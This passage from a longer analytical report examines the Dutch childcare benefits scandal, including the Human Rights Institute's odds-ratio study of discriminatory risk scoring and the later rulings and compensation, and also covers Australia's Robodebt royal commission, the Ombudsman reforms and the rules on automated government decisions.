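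The benefits department supplied a first set of data in the summer of 2021. That autumn the Institute asked for records of fraud labels and of the FSV, the tax office's register of suspected fraudsters. Another part of the tax office held these and delivered them at the end of February 2022. Each set took about five months to arrive, although the department cooperated, according to the Institute's English account on Equinet's website.

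Data protection rules required the records to stay inside the tax office, so the investigators analysed them there on laptops the office provided. The department's staff reviewed the program code but did not see the conclusions before publication. The department therefore assembled the evidence used to judge it, but the results were so unfavourable to it that there is little reason to suspect it of trimming the data.

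The Institute published the study on 15 September 2022, 21 months after the first complaint and 65 months after the data protection authority received its first tip. The department had stopped using the risk-scoring model more than three years earlier.

### Who counted as foreign

The Institute asked for data on everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 (527,838 people) or 2018 (664,036 people). Many complaints and several earlier investigations concerned 2014. The Institute added 2018 as a check because it was the last full year before the Council of State gave up the all-or-nothing reading of the law.

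The tax office does not record ethnic origin, so the Institute built its groups from other data. It counted people as "of foreign descent" if they had a foreign nationality, with or without a Dutch one, or if their citizen number indicated that they had arrived after 1 January 1989. It counted everyone else as of Dutch descent. A Dutch-born woman with Turkish parents and only a Dutch passport would therefore be in the Dutch group. If officials also treated people like her worse, the study understates the difference in treatment between the two groups.

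The Institute also had to choose groups that fell within its legal powers. In social security it can judge only racial discrimination, but the data protection authority had classified the department's conduct as discrimination by nationality. The Institute argued that unequal treatment of people of foreign descent is racial discrimination. It relied on two judgments. In one, the European Court of Human Rights found against Denmark over a rule that favoured people who had been Danish citizens for at least 28 years. The other, from the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned an employer who refused to hire immigrants.

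Two later judgments of the Court of Justice support a narrower view. They held that a distinction between EU citizens and other foreigners was not based on ethnic origin, because it did not single out any ethnic group. The Institute replied that those cases compared different groups and that Dutch law can give more protection than the EU minimum. The reply is reasonable, but a court could have taken the narrower view.

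### From a table to an odds ratio

For each process, such as selection by the risk-scoring model, the investigators sorted all recipients into a table with four cells:

| | Negative outcome (C) | Neutral or positive outcome (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign descent (A) | AC | AD |
| Dutch descent (B) | BC | BD |

AC is the number of people of foreign descent whom the process selected, AD is the number it did not select, and so on. The investigators then used a chi-square test to check whether descent and outcome were associated. For each cell, the test takes the gap between the actual number and the number expected if descent made no difference, squares it and divides it by the expected number. It then adds up the four results.

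In the invented city from earlier, the model selected 1,000 of 10,000 households. The district with many immigrant families had 2,000 households, so a model that ignored where people lived would have picked about 200 of them. The actual model picked 500. The difference is 300, so that cell contributes 300² ÷ 200, or 450, and the four cells add up to 625. If the model had ignored where people lived, chance would produce a total above 10.8 only about once in a thousand times.

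Investigators can learn little from the test about the size of a difference, because with half a million people even a trivial difference passes. All of the Institute's comparisons passed the test. The Institute measured size with the odds ratio, (AC ÷ AD) ÷ (BC ÷ BD). In the invented city this is (500 ÷ 1,500) ÷ (500 ÷ 7,500) = 5.

As a benchmark, the Institute applied the formula to a case about Spain, which had excluded domestic workers from unemployment insurance. Their special scheme covered 366,991 women and 17,171 men, while the general scheme covered 7,770,798 women and 8,101,899 men. The odds ratio is about 22. The Court of Justice had seen strong signs in these figures that the exclusion mainly affected women.

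### What the department did more often to foreign parents

The table below gives the share of each group that the department selected, labelled or registered. The odds ratios come from the Institute, except those for checks before the final award, which are calculated from its percentages. The risk ratio is the percentage for people of foreign descent divided by the percentage for people of Dutch descent.

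| Process | 2014: Dutch / foreign descent | Odds ratio | Risk ratio | 2018: Dutch / foreign descent | Odds ratio | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-scoring model | 0.33% / 2.69% | 8.39 | 8.2 | 0.16% / 0.91% | 5.74 | 5.7 |
| "High benefit, high risk" rule | 0.48% / 2.63% | 5.60 | 5.5 | 0.61% / 2.13% | 3.52 | 3.5 |
| CAF fraud team | 0.07% / 1.05% | 16.10 | 15.9 | team disbanded | | |
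| Checks before the final award | 10.37% / 16.56% | 1.72 | 1.6 | 17.82% / 21.17% | 1.24 | 1.2 |
| Any of these checks | 11.03% / 21.38% | 2.19 | 1.9 | 18.33% / 23.02% | 1.33 | 1.3 |
| "Intent or gross negligence" label | 0.48% / 3.25% | 6.99 | 6.8 | 0.05% / 0.27% | 5.08 | 5.1 |
| FSV register | 1.59% / 7.82% | 5.25 | 4.9 | 1.27% / 4.77% | 3.90 | 3.8 |

(The Institute rounded its percentages, so dividing the smallest ones gives slightly different results. For example, 1.05 ÷ 0.07 is 15, not 15.9.)

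The "high benefit, high risk" rule was a simple search that selected large benefits for closer review. A later sample suggested that the department had applied the "intent or gross negligence" label wrongly in 94 per cent of cases.

The figures for the label and the register are less reliable than the rest. Officials had noted the label in free text without a standard form, so the investigators had to search for it and may have missed some cases and wrongly included others. They could establish only that a recipient had been in the register at some point, perhaps for reasons unrelated to childcare.

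### "Eight times" and "two times"

An odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, so 8.39 does not strictly mean "8.39 times as likely". If an agency selects 90 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another, the odds of selection are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, which gives an odds ratio of 9. But a member of the first group is only 1.8 times as likely to be selected. When selection is rare, the people who are not selected make up nearly the whole group, so the odds almost equal the probability. This is why the two measures are so close for the risk-scoring model.

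The Institute read its odds ratios as "times more often", which is only slightly inaccurate when rates are this low. It also reported that foreign parents faced checks before the final award 1.6 times as often in 2014 and 1.19 times as often in 2018. Those two figures are risk ratios, while the others in its list are odds ratios. The account on Equinet's website lists 1.69 and 1.19 as odds ratios, but neither quite matches the published percentages. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion.

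NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* gave both "eight times" and "two times". "Eight times" refers to the risk-scoring model in 2014, and "two times" to a parent's chance of facing any of the four kinds of check that year. The overall figure is much lower because most checks took place before the final award, where the difference between the groups was small. The distinction between odds and chances explains little of the gap.

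Both figures are correct. "Eight times" describes the bias in the algorithm's selections, while "two times" is closer to what families experienced. Even at that lower ratio, more than one in five parents of foreign descent faced a check in 2014. Nextens reported that parents had eight times the chance of being seen as potential fraudsters, which is too broad, because the model selected fewer than 3 in 100 parents of foreign descent.

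### Turning 3.52 into 22 and 78

The case law requires that a practice affect a "considerably" greater percentage of one group but gives no number, so the Institute had to decide how large a difference was enough. Excluding the checks before the final award, the smallest odds ratio for any kind of check was 3.52, for the "high benefit, high risk" rule in 2018. Assuming equal numbers of recipients of Dutch and foreign descent, the Institute calculated 3.52 ÷ (1 + 3.52), which is about 0.78. Of every 100 people selected, 78 would then be of foreign descent and 22 of Dutch descent.

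An even-handed rule would select 50 of each, so the shift is 28 percentage points. The Institute treated a shift of more than 25 points as significant, equivalent to an odds ratio above 3. The Institute chose this cut-off itself, but all the processes except the checks before the final award exceed it.

The formula is accurate only when selection is rare. With groups of equal size, the exact share comes from the risk ratio, and the odds ratio approximates it well only when the two ratios are close. In the example with selection rates of 90 and 50 per cent, the formula gives a split of 90 to 10, but the agency would select 90 people from one group of 100 and 50 from the other, a split of 64 to 36. The "high benefit, high risk" rule selected about 2 per cent of one group and 0.6 per cent of the other, so the Institute's figure of 78 is sound.

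The groups were not the same size, however. According to the study, 12,001 of the recipients in 2018 were in the FSV register. Together with the rates in the table, this implies that about 15 per cent of recipients were of foreign descent. The "high benefit, high risk" rule would then have selected about 2,200 people of foreign descent and 3,400 of Dutch descent, so about 39 per cent of those selected would have been of foreign descent. The risk-scoring model would have selected roughly 900 from each group. The bias may be easiest to see in the model's selections, because people of foreign descent would have made up about half of them but only about 15 per cent of recipients.

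For checks before the final award, the difference fell short of the Institute's cut-off. The Institute relied instead on another rule from the case law, under which a smaller difference can suffice if it is persistent and fairly constant over a long period. This is the weakest part of the finding, because the Institute had data for only two years, and the gap narrowed from 6 percentage points in the first to 3 in the second.

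### The government's objections

The cabinet replied in November 2022 in the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022). It had already acknowledged in May that there was institutional racism in parts of the department's checks. But it thought the statistics did not establish why parents of foreign descent were over-represented, and doubted that the Institute had sufficiently accounted for who receives childcare benefit. It said the department held no data on ethnicity, could not reproduce the analysis, and had never selected people by surname or birthplace. It also objected that the Institute had examined the origin only of people in the FSV who had received childcare benefit in the two years, rather than everyone in it.

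The cabinet was right that the gap could have explanations other than origin. Families on low incomes receive the largest benefits, so a rule that selects large benefits will select more of them. If families of foreign descent are poorer on average, the rule will select more of them too, without anyone considering their origin. The Institute had not asked for data on income. It tested some other explanations by comparing parents of the same sex, with similar numbers of children, or using the same type of childcare, and the gap remained in every comparison. Among parents who used childminders in 2014, the odds ratio for any check was 2.77, and among those who used childcare centres it was 2.09.

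Even if income had fully explained the disparity, the complaint would not have been defeated, because selection by benefit size would only be how the indirect discrimination worked. The study needed only to shift the burden of proof, not to prove discrimination. The department could then offer its explanations and justifications in each individual case.

The complaint that the department could not reproduce the analysis is hard to believe, because the Institute had used nationality and registration data from the tax office, on the tax office's own laptops, and department staff had reviewed the code. The objection about the register is correct, but the Institute had already raised it.

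Nextens reported in September 2022 that the cabinet had wanted to avoid this shift in the burden of proof. In its November letter, the cabinet nevertheless promised to follow the Institute's rulings on individual complaints, although the law did not require it to. By then 70 people had asked for a ruling.

### Six rulings out of six

The Institute began considering the individual complaints in December 2022. By November 2024 it had published six rulings. All six found unlawful indirect discrimination on grounds of race, and none found direct discrimination. State Secretary Nora Achahbar described these results in her answers to an MP's questions (Heite and Achahbar, 2024, *Vragen van het lid Heite*).

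The department's justification failed on necessity because the department did not prove, as it had to, that it could not have achieved its aim by less drastic means. Proving this would have been difficult because the law on recovery had since changed to let the department consider the harm to a family, and the state could hardly argue that a milder approach was impossible after adopting one.

The Institute found no direct discrimination, because the department had used neutral criteria in these cases and the parents' origin had played no part. The risk-scoring model had used nationality as an indicator, but it had selected very few parents, and each ruling concerned what had happened to one parent.

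After its early defeats, the department stopped contesting indirect discrimination in cases where it saw no justification. In the case that led to the sixth ruling, on 23 September 2024, it admitted indirect discrimination in its written defence. It continued to deny direct discrimination.

The Institute also let more people rely on the study by extending the presumption to complaints about years other than 2014 and 2018, to people with surnames it regarded as foreign, and to parents with a child of non-Dutch descent. The government accepted that this did not change the definition of indirect discrimination. The study had not measured how the department treated people with foreign surnames, so for them the presumption rests on analogy.

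According to *A Colonial Echo* (Vos, 2025), an opinion piece in the *Curaçao Chronicle*, the Institute ruled for the first time in July 2025 that the department had also discriminated directly. Vos calls this deliberate ethnic profiling, but the ruling does not necessarily mean the discrimination was deliberate, because direct discrimination does not require intent.

The rulings were slow and brought parents little money. There were six in 21 months, and at that rate 70 complaints would take about twenty years, although the department's concessions should have speeded up later cases. Parents did not need a ruling to receive compensation, and most of those who complained had already been paid. The department offered to cover their legal and travel costs, and considered case by case whether to pay anything more. Parents mainly gained an official finding that the state had discriminated against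 them.

### A law that leaves out most of government

The Institute could judge these complaints only because of an exception in the General Equal Treatment Act. The Act mainly governs relations between private parties, such as employers and employees or shops and customers. It also covers the state when it acts like a private party, for instance as an employer, but generally not what Dutch lawyers call unilateral government acts, such as levying tax, granting permits or stopping people in the street. The reasoning when parliament passed the Act was that the constitution already forbade government discrimination and that people had sufficient ways to challenge it.

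The exception is Article 7a, which forbids racial discrimination in social protection, including benefits. The *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026) describes the odd results. A parent can ask the Institute whether the benefits department discriminated by race, but a taxpayer with the same complaint about the income tax department has to go to court. Because the exception covers only race, someone who suspects that a benefit decision depended on sex or religion cannot use it.

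This limit does not explain why the Institute stayed out of the childcare affair until 2021. In July 2016, nine months before the data protection authority received its first tip about the tax office, the Institute had used Article 7a to rule on a municipality's welfare fraud investigation of four men of Somali and Ethiopian descent. It found direct discrimination against one of them, because the investigator's report had mentioned that some Somalis claimed benefits in the Netherlands while living in England.

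The evidence in the four men's case was a sentence in a file, and an individual complaint was enough to uncover it. The childcare cases required a count of the whole population, which the Institute carried out only after other bodies had published their findings.

A committee of the upper house recommended extending the Act to cover the government in June 2022. The Institute and two other anti-discrimination bodies asked for the same in March 2023, as did the lower house's fraud inquiry in 2024. The interior ministry began studying the idea in autumn 2023, and in March 2026 the minister announced a bill that would cover all unilateral government acts and all the grounds in the Act. The minister estimated the cost at €3.5 million a year, mostly for extra work at the Institute and local anti-discrimination offices, and aimed to have a draft ready for public consultation after the summer of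 2026.

The Act, like EU law, currently allows only a closed list of exceptions for direct discrimination. Through the bill, the minister also wants an "open" system for government acts, in which the government could defend direct discrimination in the same way as indirect discrimination. The minister argues that the government acts in the public interest, which is too varied for a fixed list of exceptions, and that the test would be strict. But the change would give an agency that had used nationality or sex as a risk indicator a defence that the Act does not now allow. In social security, EU law would still rule out this defence for race.

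Extending the Act would not make the Institute's rulings binding. The Institute can go to court, but according to the minister it has not yet seen a reason to do so. It did not need to in the childcare cases because the cabinet had promised to follow its rulings, though an agency in a future case may not make that promise.

### The compensation scheme

The state compensates victims through a scheme that does not depend on the Institute. Parents could apply until the end of 2023. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), 69,218 of the 69,577 applicants had completed an assessment or withdrawn from it by the end of 2025. The recovery organisation had recognised 43,753 as victims, and 43,301 of them had received at least €30,000. The average award was €40,418.

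For material damage, the scheme pays 25 per cent of the amount a parent lost. For distress, it pays €500 for each half-year that the problems lasted, up to the date of the decision. The total is at least €30,000. The mother in the earlier example had to repay €10,800 because she had paid €100 too little towards her childcare. If her problems lasted ten years, she would be due €2,700 for material damage and €10,000 for distress. With the €10,800 itself, that makes €23,500, so she would get the minimum of €30,000. About 61 per cent of recognised victims received no more than the minimum.

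Most of the delay came before these assessments. By April 2021, 31,325 people had applied and the organisation had assessed 1,607. It reached the halfway point only at the end of 2023. A quick first check was also unreliable. It missed about 14,740 victims, a third of the eventual total, whom staff identified when they looked more closely. By the end of 2025, the organisation had received 19,903 formal objections to its decisions and dealt with 11,200.

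Many parents also claim for further damage, such as illness or the loss of a home. A government commission calculated such damage case by case, but by 2024, after four years, its advice had led to only 540 decisions. Parents can now go either to a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, a member of the Dutch royal family, or to a government website. They can get an offer through the website in about a month, while the foundation takes three times as long, yet four in five choose the foundation, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Their preference is understandable, since the website belongs to the ministry responsible for the affair.

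The foundation settles about 300 claims a month but would need to settle at least 675 for the government to make every parent an offer by the end of 2027. Sandra Palmen, whose superiors ignored her memo in 2017, is now state secretary for the recovery operation and responsible for meeting that target. She set up a task force in September 2026. In October, Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that the government nevertheless expected to miss the deadline, and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. The same month, the cabinet sent parliament a bill to set clearer steps and deadlines for the help that municipalities give victims (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

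The budget for the whole operation is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. About €1.8 billion of that is for awards to parents in the first assessment. The operation also pays for further damage, debt relief, payments to children and former partners, support from municipalities, and its own staff.

### Twenty thousand disputed awards

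In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not been victims, citing seven sources close to the operation and internal emails and memos (summarised in NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The recovery organisation had recognised these parents as victims because the department had supposedly stopped their benefit without first sending a letter giving them a chance to respond. The tax office had records indicating that many of them did get a letter. Officials warned about this from the start, but successive state secretaries blocked the use of the records.

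The ministry did not explicitly deny the findings. It said that many people had assumed the records were incomplete, so the government had chosen to believe parents who said they had received no letter. Earlier in 2026, the government's audit service confirmed that the records existed and found no reason to doubt their accuracy.

If the figure is right, the state paid at least €600 million to people who did not qualify on this ground. Some of them may have qualified on another, for example if they had lost a whole year's benefit over a small error. The ministry says it cannot know without reassessing every file. The decision to believe parents is easier to defend for 2020, when the tax office had just admitted to misleading several investigators, than for the years after officials had pointed to the letters.

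The report also weakens one piece of evidence the Institute cited in its study, the national statistics office's finding that almost half of the recognised victims were born abroad. If the organisation wrongly recognised many people as victims, that figure is not a reliable measure of who was harmed. The odds ratios are unaffected because the Institute calculated them from records of whom the department had selected.

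### Two court rulings in November 2026

One of two court rulings published on 25 November 2026 concerned a woman who believed that the tax office had wrongly labelled her with "intent or gross negligence". The compensation scheme has a separate payment for people wrongly given this label, but the benefits department, Dienst Toeslagen, refused her the payment because it had found no sign of the label in its systems. She objected that she could not check this, and the Council of State (Raad van State) largely agreed in an interim ruling. According to its *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026), the department does not have to hand over the whole recovery file, but it cannot just report that there was no label. If the file contains nothing relevant, the department must explain how it searched and in which systems. It has ten weeks to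 make a new decision.

The Institute's investigators had run into the same problem. Officials had recorded the label in free text, so a search could easily miss it. Missed labels made little difference to a comparison covering hundreds of thousands of people, but a missed label can decide one parent's claim.

In the other ruling, an interim judgment, the district court in The Hague held that the state had acted unlawfully towards three children of one victim. *Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026) reports that the state had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from their mother over eight years, and that the family lost its home twice. The court held that the state could have foreseen the harm to the children. It also referred to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes a child's interests a primary consideration in decisions that affect the child.

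Two of the children had already received €8,000 each from the compensation scheme, and the third €6,000. Their mother had got back almost €200,000, all of which went to her debts. The court has not yet decided how much the children are owed, because other problems in the family may also have harmed them. It called the case exceptional even within the scandal and stressed that the judgment does not automatically apply to other children. On 3 December, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put questions about both rulings to the state secretary in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

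## Australia, 2022 to 2026: the royal commission, reform and compensation

When income averaging ended in November 2019, most of the documents explaining how it had lasted so long were still inside two departments. A new federal government took office in May 2022 and on 18 August set up a royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. It asked her to find out who had created Robodebt and why, how officials had handled warnings and complaints, and how the scheme had harmed people. She reported on 7 July 2023, eight years and three months after the first pilot.

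The royal commission came too late to protect anyone from Robodebt, but its findings make it possible to check what the Ombudsman could have discovered in 2017 and whether the office lacked powers or failed to use them.

### What the royal commission obtained

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 200 notices requiring written information and 180 requiring documents. In response, the federal government handed over more than 958,000 documents. Holmes heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, and the commission streamed the hearings live. The witnesses included Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as minister for social services in 2015 and later became prime minister.

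Direct evidence of what had happened was scarce, so Holmes relied heavily on emails and briefings. With the full set, she could compare the February 2015 briefing to ministers, which mentioned the need for legislation, with the Cabinet proposal, which denied it. Both included the same number of planned reviews, and the expected savings had barely changed, from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. Holmes concluded that nobody closely involved could have believed the plan had fundamentally changed. This refuted the explanation Social Services gave the Ombudsman in 2017, that Human Services had revised the plan to meet Social Services' legal concerns.

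The documents also showed that in 2014 Human Services had tested averaged debts against debts that staff calculated by hand. Just over 95 per cent of the amounts differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

### The powers the Ombudsman left unused

An agency faces no penalty for ignoring an informal request from the Ombudsman under section 8 of the Ombudsman Act, but refusing a formal notice under section 9 without a reasonable excuse is an offence. Fellows (2024) points out in *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Bill 2024*, a briefing for members of parliament, that the Ombudsman's office sent no section 9 notices about Robodebt.

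| | Ombudsman, 2017 | Royal commission, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Could compel them, but only made requests | 180 compulsory notices |
| Answers from officials | Could compel them, but only made requests | 200 compulsory notices, 115 witnesses |
| Ministers | Could not investigate their actions | Questioned them in public |
| Hearings | Investigated in private | 303 hours, streamed live |
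| Duration | Three months | Under eleven months |

Iain Anderson, who became Ombudsman in August 2022, wrote in a statement to the commission that the departments had sometimes sent summaries or pasted extracts of legal advice instead of the documents, had interpreted clear requests in a strained way, and had used every contact with the office to press their case (Anderson, 2023). In his experience, none of this was usual. He also thought the 2017 inquiry was very short for such a major issue, since an own-initiative investigation can take a year.

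The Ombudsman did have less power than the royal commission in two respects. It could not have questioned Morrison about his own decisions, and the Attorney-General could have withheld Cabinet deliberations from it. But it did not need Morrison's testimony or Cabinet deliberations to discover that averaging was unlawful and inaccurate. The legal advice and the 2014 test were ordinary departmental records, and a section 9 notice for all legal advice and accuracy tests on averaging would have covered both. Officials could still have left documents out, but they would have risked prosecution.

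The royal commission suggested that the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office had assumed public servants would follow their code of conduct. That assumption was reasonable at the start of an inquiry, but by late February 2017 staff had caught Social Services leaving out an opinion, and the office still sent no notice. The office therefore failed mostly by not using its powers. In a 2023 press release, *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission*, it promised that Anderson would use his full powers where necessary.

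### Four failed checks

Holmes found it "disheartening" that Robodebt had met no hindrance from the Ombudsman, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the Information Commissioner or the Office of Legal Services Coordination, a unit of the Attorney-General's Department that oversees agencies' legal work. She found that the Ombudsman's 2017 report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" (quoted in The Canberra Times, *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*).

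This grouping is harsh on the tribunal, because its members repeatedly ruled against averaging and the department decided not to apply their reasoning to anyone else. The outline of the commission's report is worded more carefully, describing checks that "did not or could not" prevent the scheme from continuing.

*Beyond 'quiet criticism'* (2023), a post on the public law blog AUSPUBLAW, finds the weakness in how the institutions complemented each other. The Ombudsman should have made up for the courts' inability to act without a dispute, since it can open an inquiry on its own initiative. The post also argues that oversight bodies other than courts are not independent enough of government to scrutinise it properly. The unused notices are consistent with this argument, but also with simple haste.

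### Fifty-seven recommendations

Holmes made 57 recommendations, including one made as a closing observation. Two concerned automated decisions. The first was that the government consider legislating a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. People affected would have a clear path to a review, departments would explain the process in plain language on their websites, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The second was that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, both technically and for fairness, bias and ease of use. Because both recommendations were only to "consider" action, the government could accept them without committing to act.

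Holmes made five recommendations about the Ombudsman. She wanted agencies and their staff to have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to assist an investigation, and the Ombudsman to have access to agencies' records similar to the Auditor-General's. She also wanted agencies' legal divisions to oversee replies to own-initiative investigations, a log to be kept of the Ombudsman's contacts with the agency, and the Ombudsman to have the power to refer questions to the tribunal's successor.

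Other recommendations by the royal commission responded to officials' burying of legal doubts. Budget proposals should state whether they need new legislation and attach any legal advice on the point. Agencies should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not, a rule that would have applied to the Clayton Utz draft of 2018. The new tribunal should publish first-instance social security decisions that involve significant conclusions of law.

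In November 2023 the government accepted all but one of the royal commission's 57 recommendations, some only in principle. It rejected the closing observation, which said freedom of information law should no longer exempt Cabinet documents as a class. The 2015 proposal that hid the use of income averaging was a Cabinet document, so the public will still find it hard to obtain similar proposals.

| Subject | Position in late 2026 |
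|---|---|
| Duty to assist the Ombudsman | In force since February 2025 |
| Ombudsman's access to agency records | In force since February 2025 |
| Legal advice in budget proposals | Implemented, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission |
| New tribunal | Created by an Act of 2024 |
| Legal framework for automated decisions | Attorney-General developing one since July 2026 |
| Body to audit automated decisions | None |
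| Cabinet documents | Rejected |

### The Ombudsman's new powers

The Parliament of Australia's *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025* (2025) imposes a broader duty to assist than Holmes had asked for. The duty covers all of the Ombudsman's work, including early inquiries and checks on whether an agency has followed recommendations. The Act sets no penalty for breaching it, so enforcement presumably depends on the public service's disciplinary rules.

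The Act also lets the Ombudsman's investigators search an agency's electronic records remotely, after giving written notice of the time. An agency head who does not provide reasonable help with the search commits an offence, punishable by a fine of up to 10 penalty units (about A$3,300 when the Act took effect). The agency can refuse remote access if it would pose an unacceptable security risk, but investigators can then inspect the records in person. The Attorney-General can still withhold some documents by certificate.

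The search power lets investigators look for documents they do not know exist, but its limits will depend on who decides what is relevant. The government expected agencies to partition their systems so that the Ombudsman sees only what is relevant to the investigation. According to the Parliament of Australia, Anderson told the Senate committee examining the bill that relevance was for his office to decide, and that he expected to use remote access only when necessary.

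Civil Liberties Australia told the committee that the reform was "piecemeal" because the Ombudsman still cannot decide a complaint or make an agency change its mind. Matthew Groves, the law professor who later examined the Ombudsman's failure, called the bill a small and sensible step alongside the new tribunal and the revival of the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body on administrative law. Paul Fletcher, an opposition MP, told parliament that the opposition understood that agency heads already assisted the Ombudsman as a general practice (Fletcher (2024)), but the events of 2017 are evidence against this.

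### Rules for automated decisions

Progress on automated decisions has been much slower. In its 2023 response the government committed only to considering a monitoring body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Attorney-General's Department ran a public consultation on a legal framework from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025 (*Automated decision-making reform*). In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would develop a framework for federal agencies, which Pollock (2026) lists among several AI safety priorities in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*.

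The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), guidance for officials who want new legislation, warns that Senate committees will examine any provision that authorises automated decisions. The committees look at whether software would make discretionary judgments and whether officials consulted the Attorney-General's Department. This check works only when an agency asks for legislation, and Human Services got Robodebt through Cabinet by denying that it needed any.

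The second safeguard, a transparency duty in privacy law, takes effect on 10 December 2026. From then, privacy policies must describe the kinds of personal information that computer programs use to make significant decisions, and the types of decision. Human Services could have met such a duty in 2016 by stating that it used tax office income data to identify overpayments, without mentioning averaging.

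In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill to implement both of Holmes's recommendations. According to the parliamentary tracker OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess the risks before automating, explain decisions to the people affected, and let staff override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register of systems and let the Ombudsman audit them. Four of Chaney's earlier bills dropped off the parliamentary agenda without passing, so this one probably matters more as pressure on the government than as likely law.

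### The aged care tool

Chaney's main example is the Integrated Assessment Tool, software that since 1 November 2025 has determined how much government-funded home support an older person receives. Human assessors collect the information but can no longer override the result. Officials decided to remove that power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, less than a year after Holmes reported, according to evidence in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The information service Aged Care Guide reports that the department did not trial the algorithm before the rollout.

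It also reports that reviewers upheld 92 results and changed or set aside 132, which is 59 per cent of the 224 they ruled on. Another 215 people withdrew their requests for review, and 102 had no legal right to one. People who seek a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result, so the overall error rate is probably lower, but nobody can calculate it from these figures.

By April 2026, five months after the rollout, the Ombudsman was investigating, about as quickly as in 2017, when it opened its inquiry four months after Robodebt's full launch. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the office was examining complaints, not the algorithm itself. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, however, two commissioners described it as an investigation into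 the use of the tool. The difference matters because the 2017 inquiry also focused on people's experience of the system and did not resolve whether its central rule was valid.

The human rights commissioners took a public position this time, which their office had not done in 2017. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), Chaney credits complaints, the Ombudsman's investigation and a Senate revolt with forcing a concession that lets staff correct "clearly incorrect" results. The concession applies only in aged care.

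### Whether the reforms would have exposed averaging in 2017

If the 2025 Act had been in force, the Ombudsman's staff could have searched Human Services' records for "averaging" and "smoothing", the department's other word for averaging. They would probably have found the 2014 test and the two legal opinions the department had withheld. The test in particular would have made it hard for the Ombudsman to state publicly that the debts were accurate on the available information.

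But someone in an office that sent no compulsory notices would have had to decide to search. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, had also deleted the passage about legality, although his office already had the 2014 advice. More documents would have strengthened his staff's argument but might not have changed his decision. The enacted reforms make exposure more likely, but not certain.

Published tribunal decisions might have done more. If the tribunal had published Terry Carney's ruling, made a month before the Ombudsman's report, welfare lawyers could have cited it for every other client, and the Ombudsman could have relied on it instead of choosing between two departmental opinions. The budget rule could have stopped the scheme earliest, in March 2015, but only if officials had described the plan honestly. They had removed averaging from their description.

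The audit body, which Australia still does not have, is the recommendation most likely to have worked, because an auditor would not have had to resolve the legal dispute. Suppose an auditor picked ten averaged debts at random and recalculated them from payslips. If 95 per cent of averaged amounts were different, as in the department's test, there would be about a 99 per cent chance that at least eight of the ten differed. Some differences might be small, but the auditor would also see their size. The check would have taken a few weeks, and the department could not have answered it with another legal opinion.

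### Refunds and settlements

The refunds the government agreed to in 2020 averaged roughly A$1,960 a person. They returned money the government had no right to collect and did not compensate anyone for distress. The Federal Court approved the settlement of the recipients' class action in 2021.

Victims later returned to court with evidence the royal commission had uncovered about what officials knew, and in 2025 they reached a second settlement, named after the applicant Knox. People can receive fixed or individually assessed payments from it. Individual assessment matters for people whose losses went far beyond the debt, while fixed payments avoid the kind of case-by-case calculation that delayed the Dutch scheme.

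Some victims still live on income-tested benefits, which a payment could have reduced. Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to prevent this. According to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), the payments will not count as income or compensation under social security law. The bill became law eight days after its introduction and 137 months after the first pilot.

### Sanctions and corruption findings

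Holmes put her referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter so that publicity would not prejudice later proceedings. The referrals went to the federal police, the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a professional body for lawyers, department heads and the public service commission. The chapter became public nearly two and a half years later, after all these investigations had ended, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

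The public service's disciplinary inquiry found that current and former officials had broken its code of conduct. But a department can demote, fine or dismiss only people who still work there. Holmes had recommended changing the law to make clear that the Public Service Commissioner could investigate former agency heads, and to allow formal declarations of misconduct against former staff.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it. It opened an investigation in April 2025, 21 months after the referral, and a deputy commissioner led it because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. In March 2026 it found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

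- Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal.
- Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

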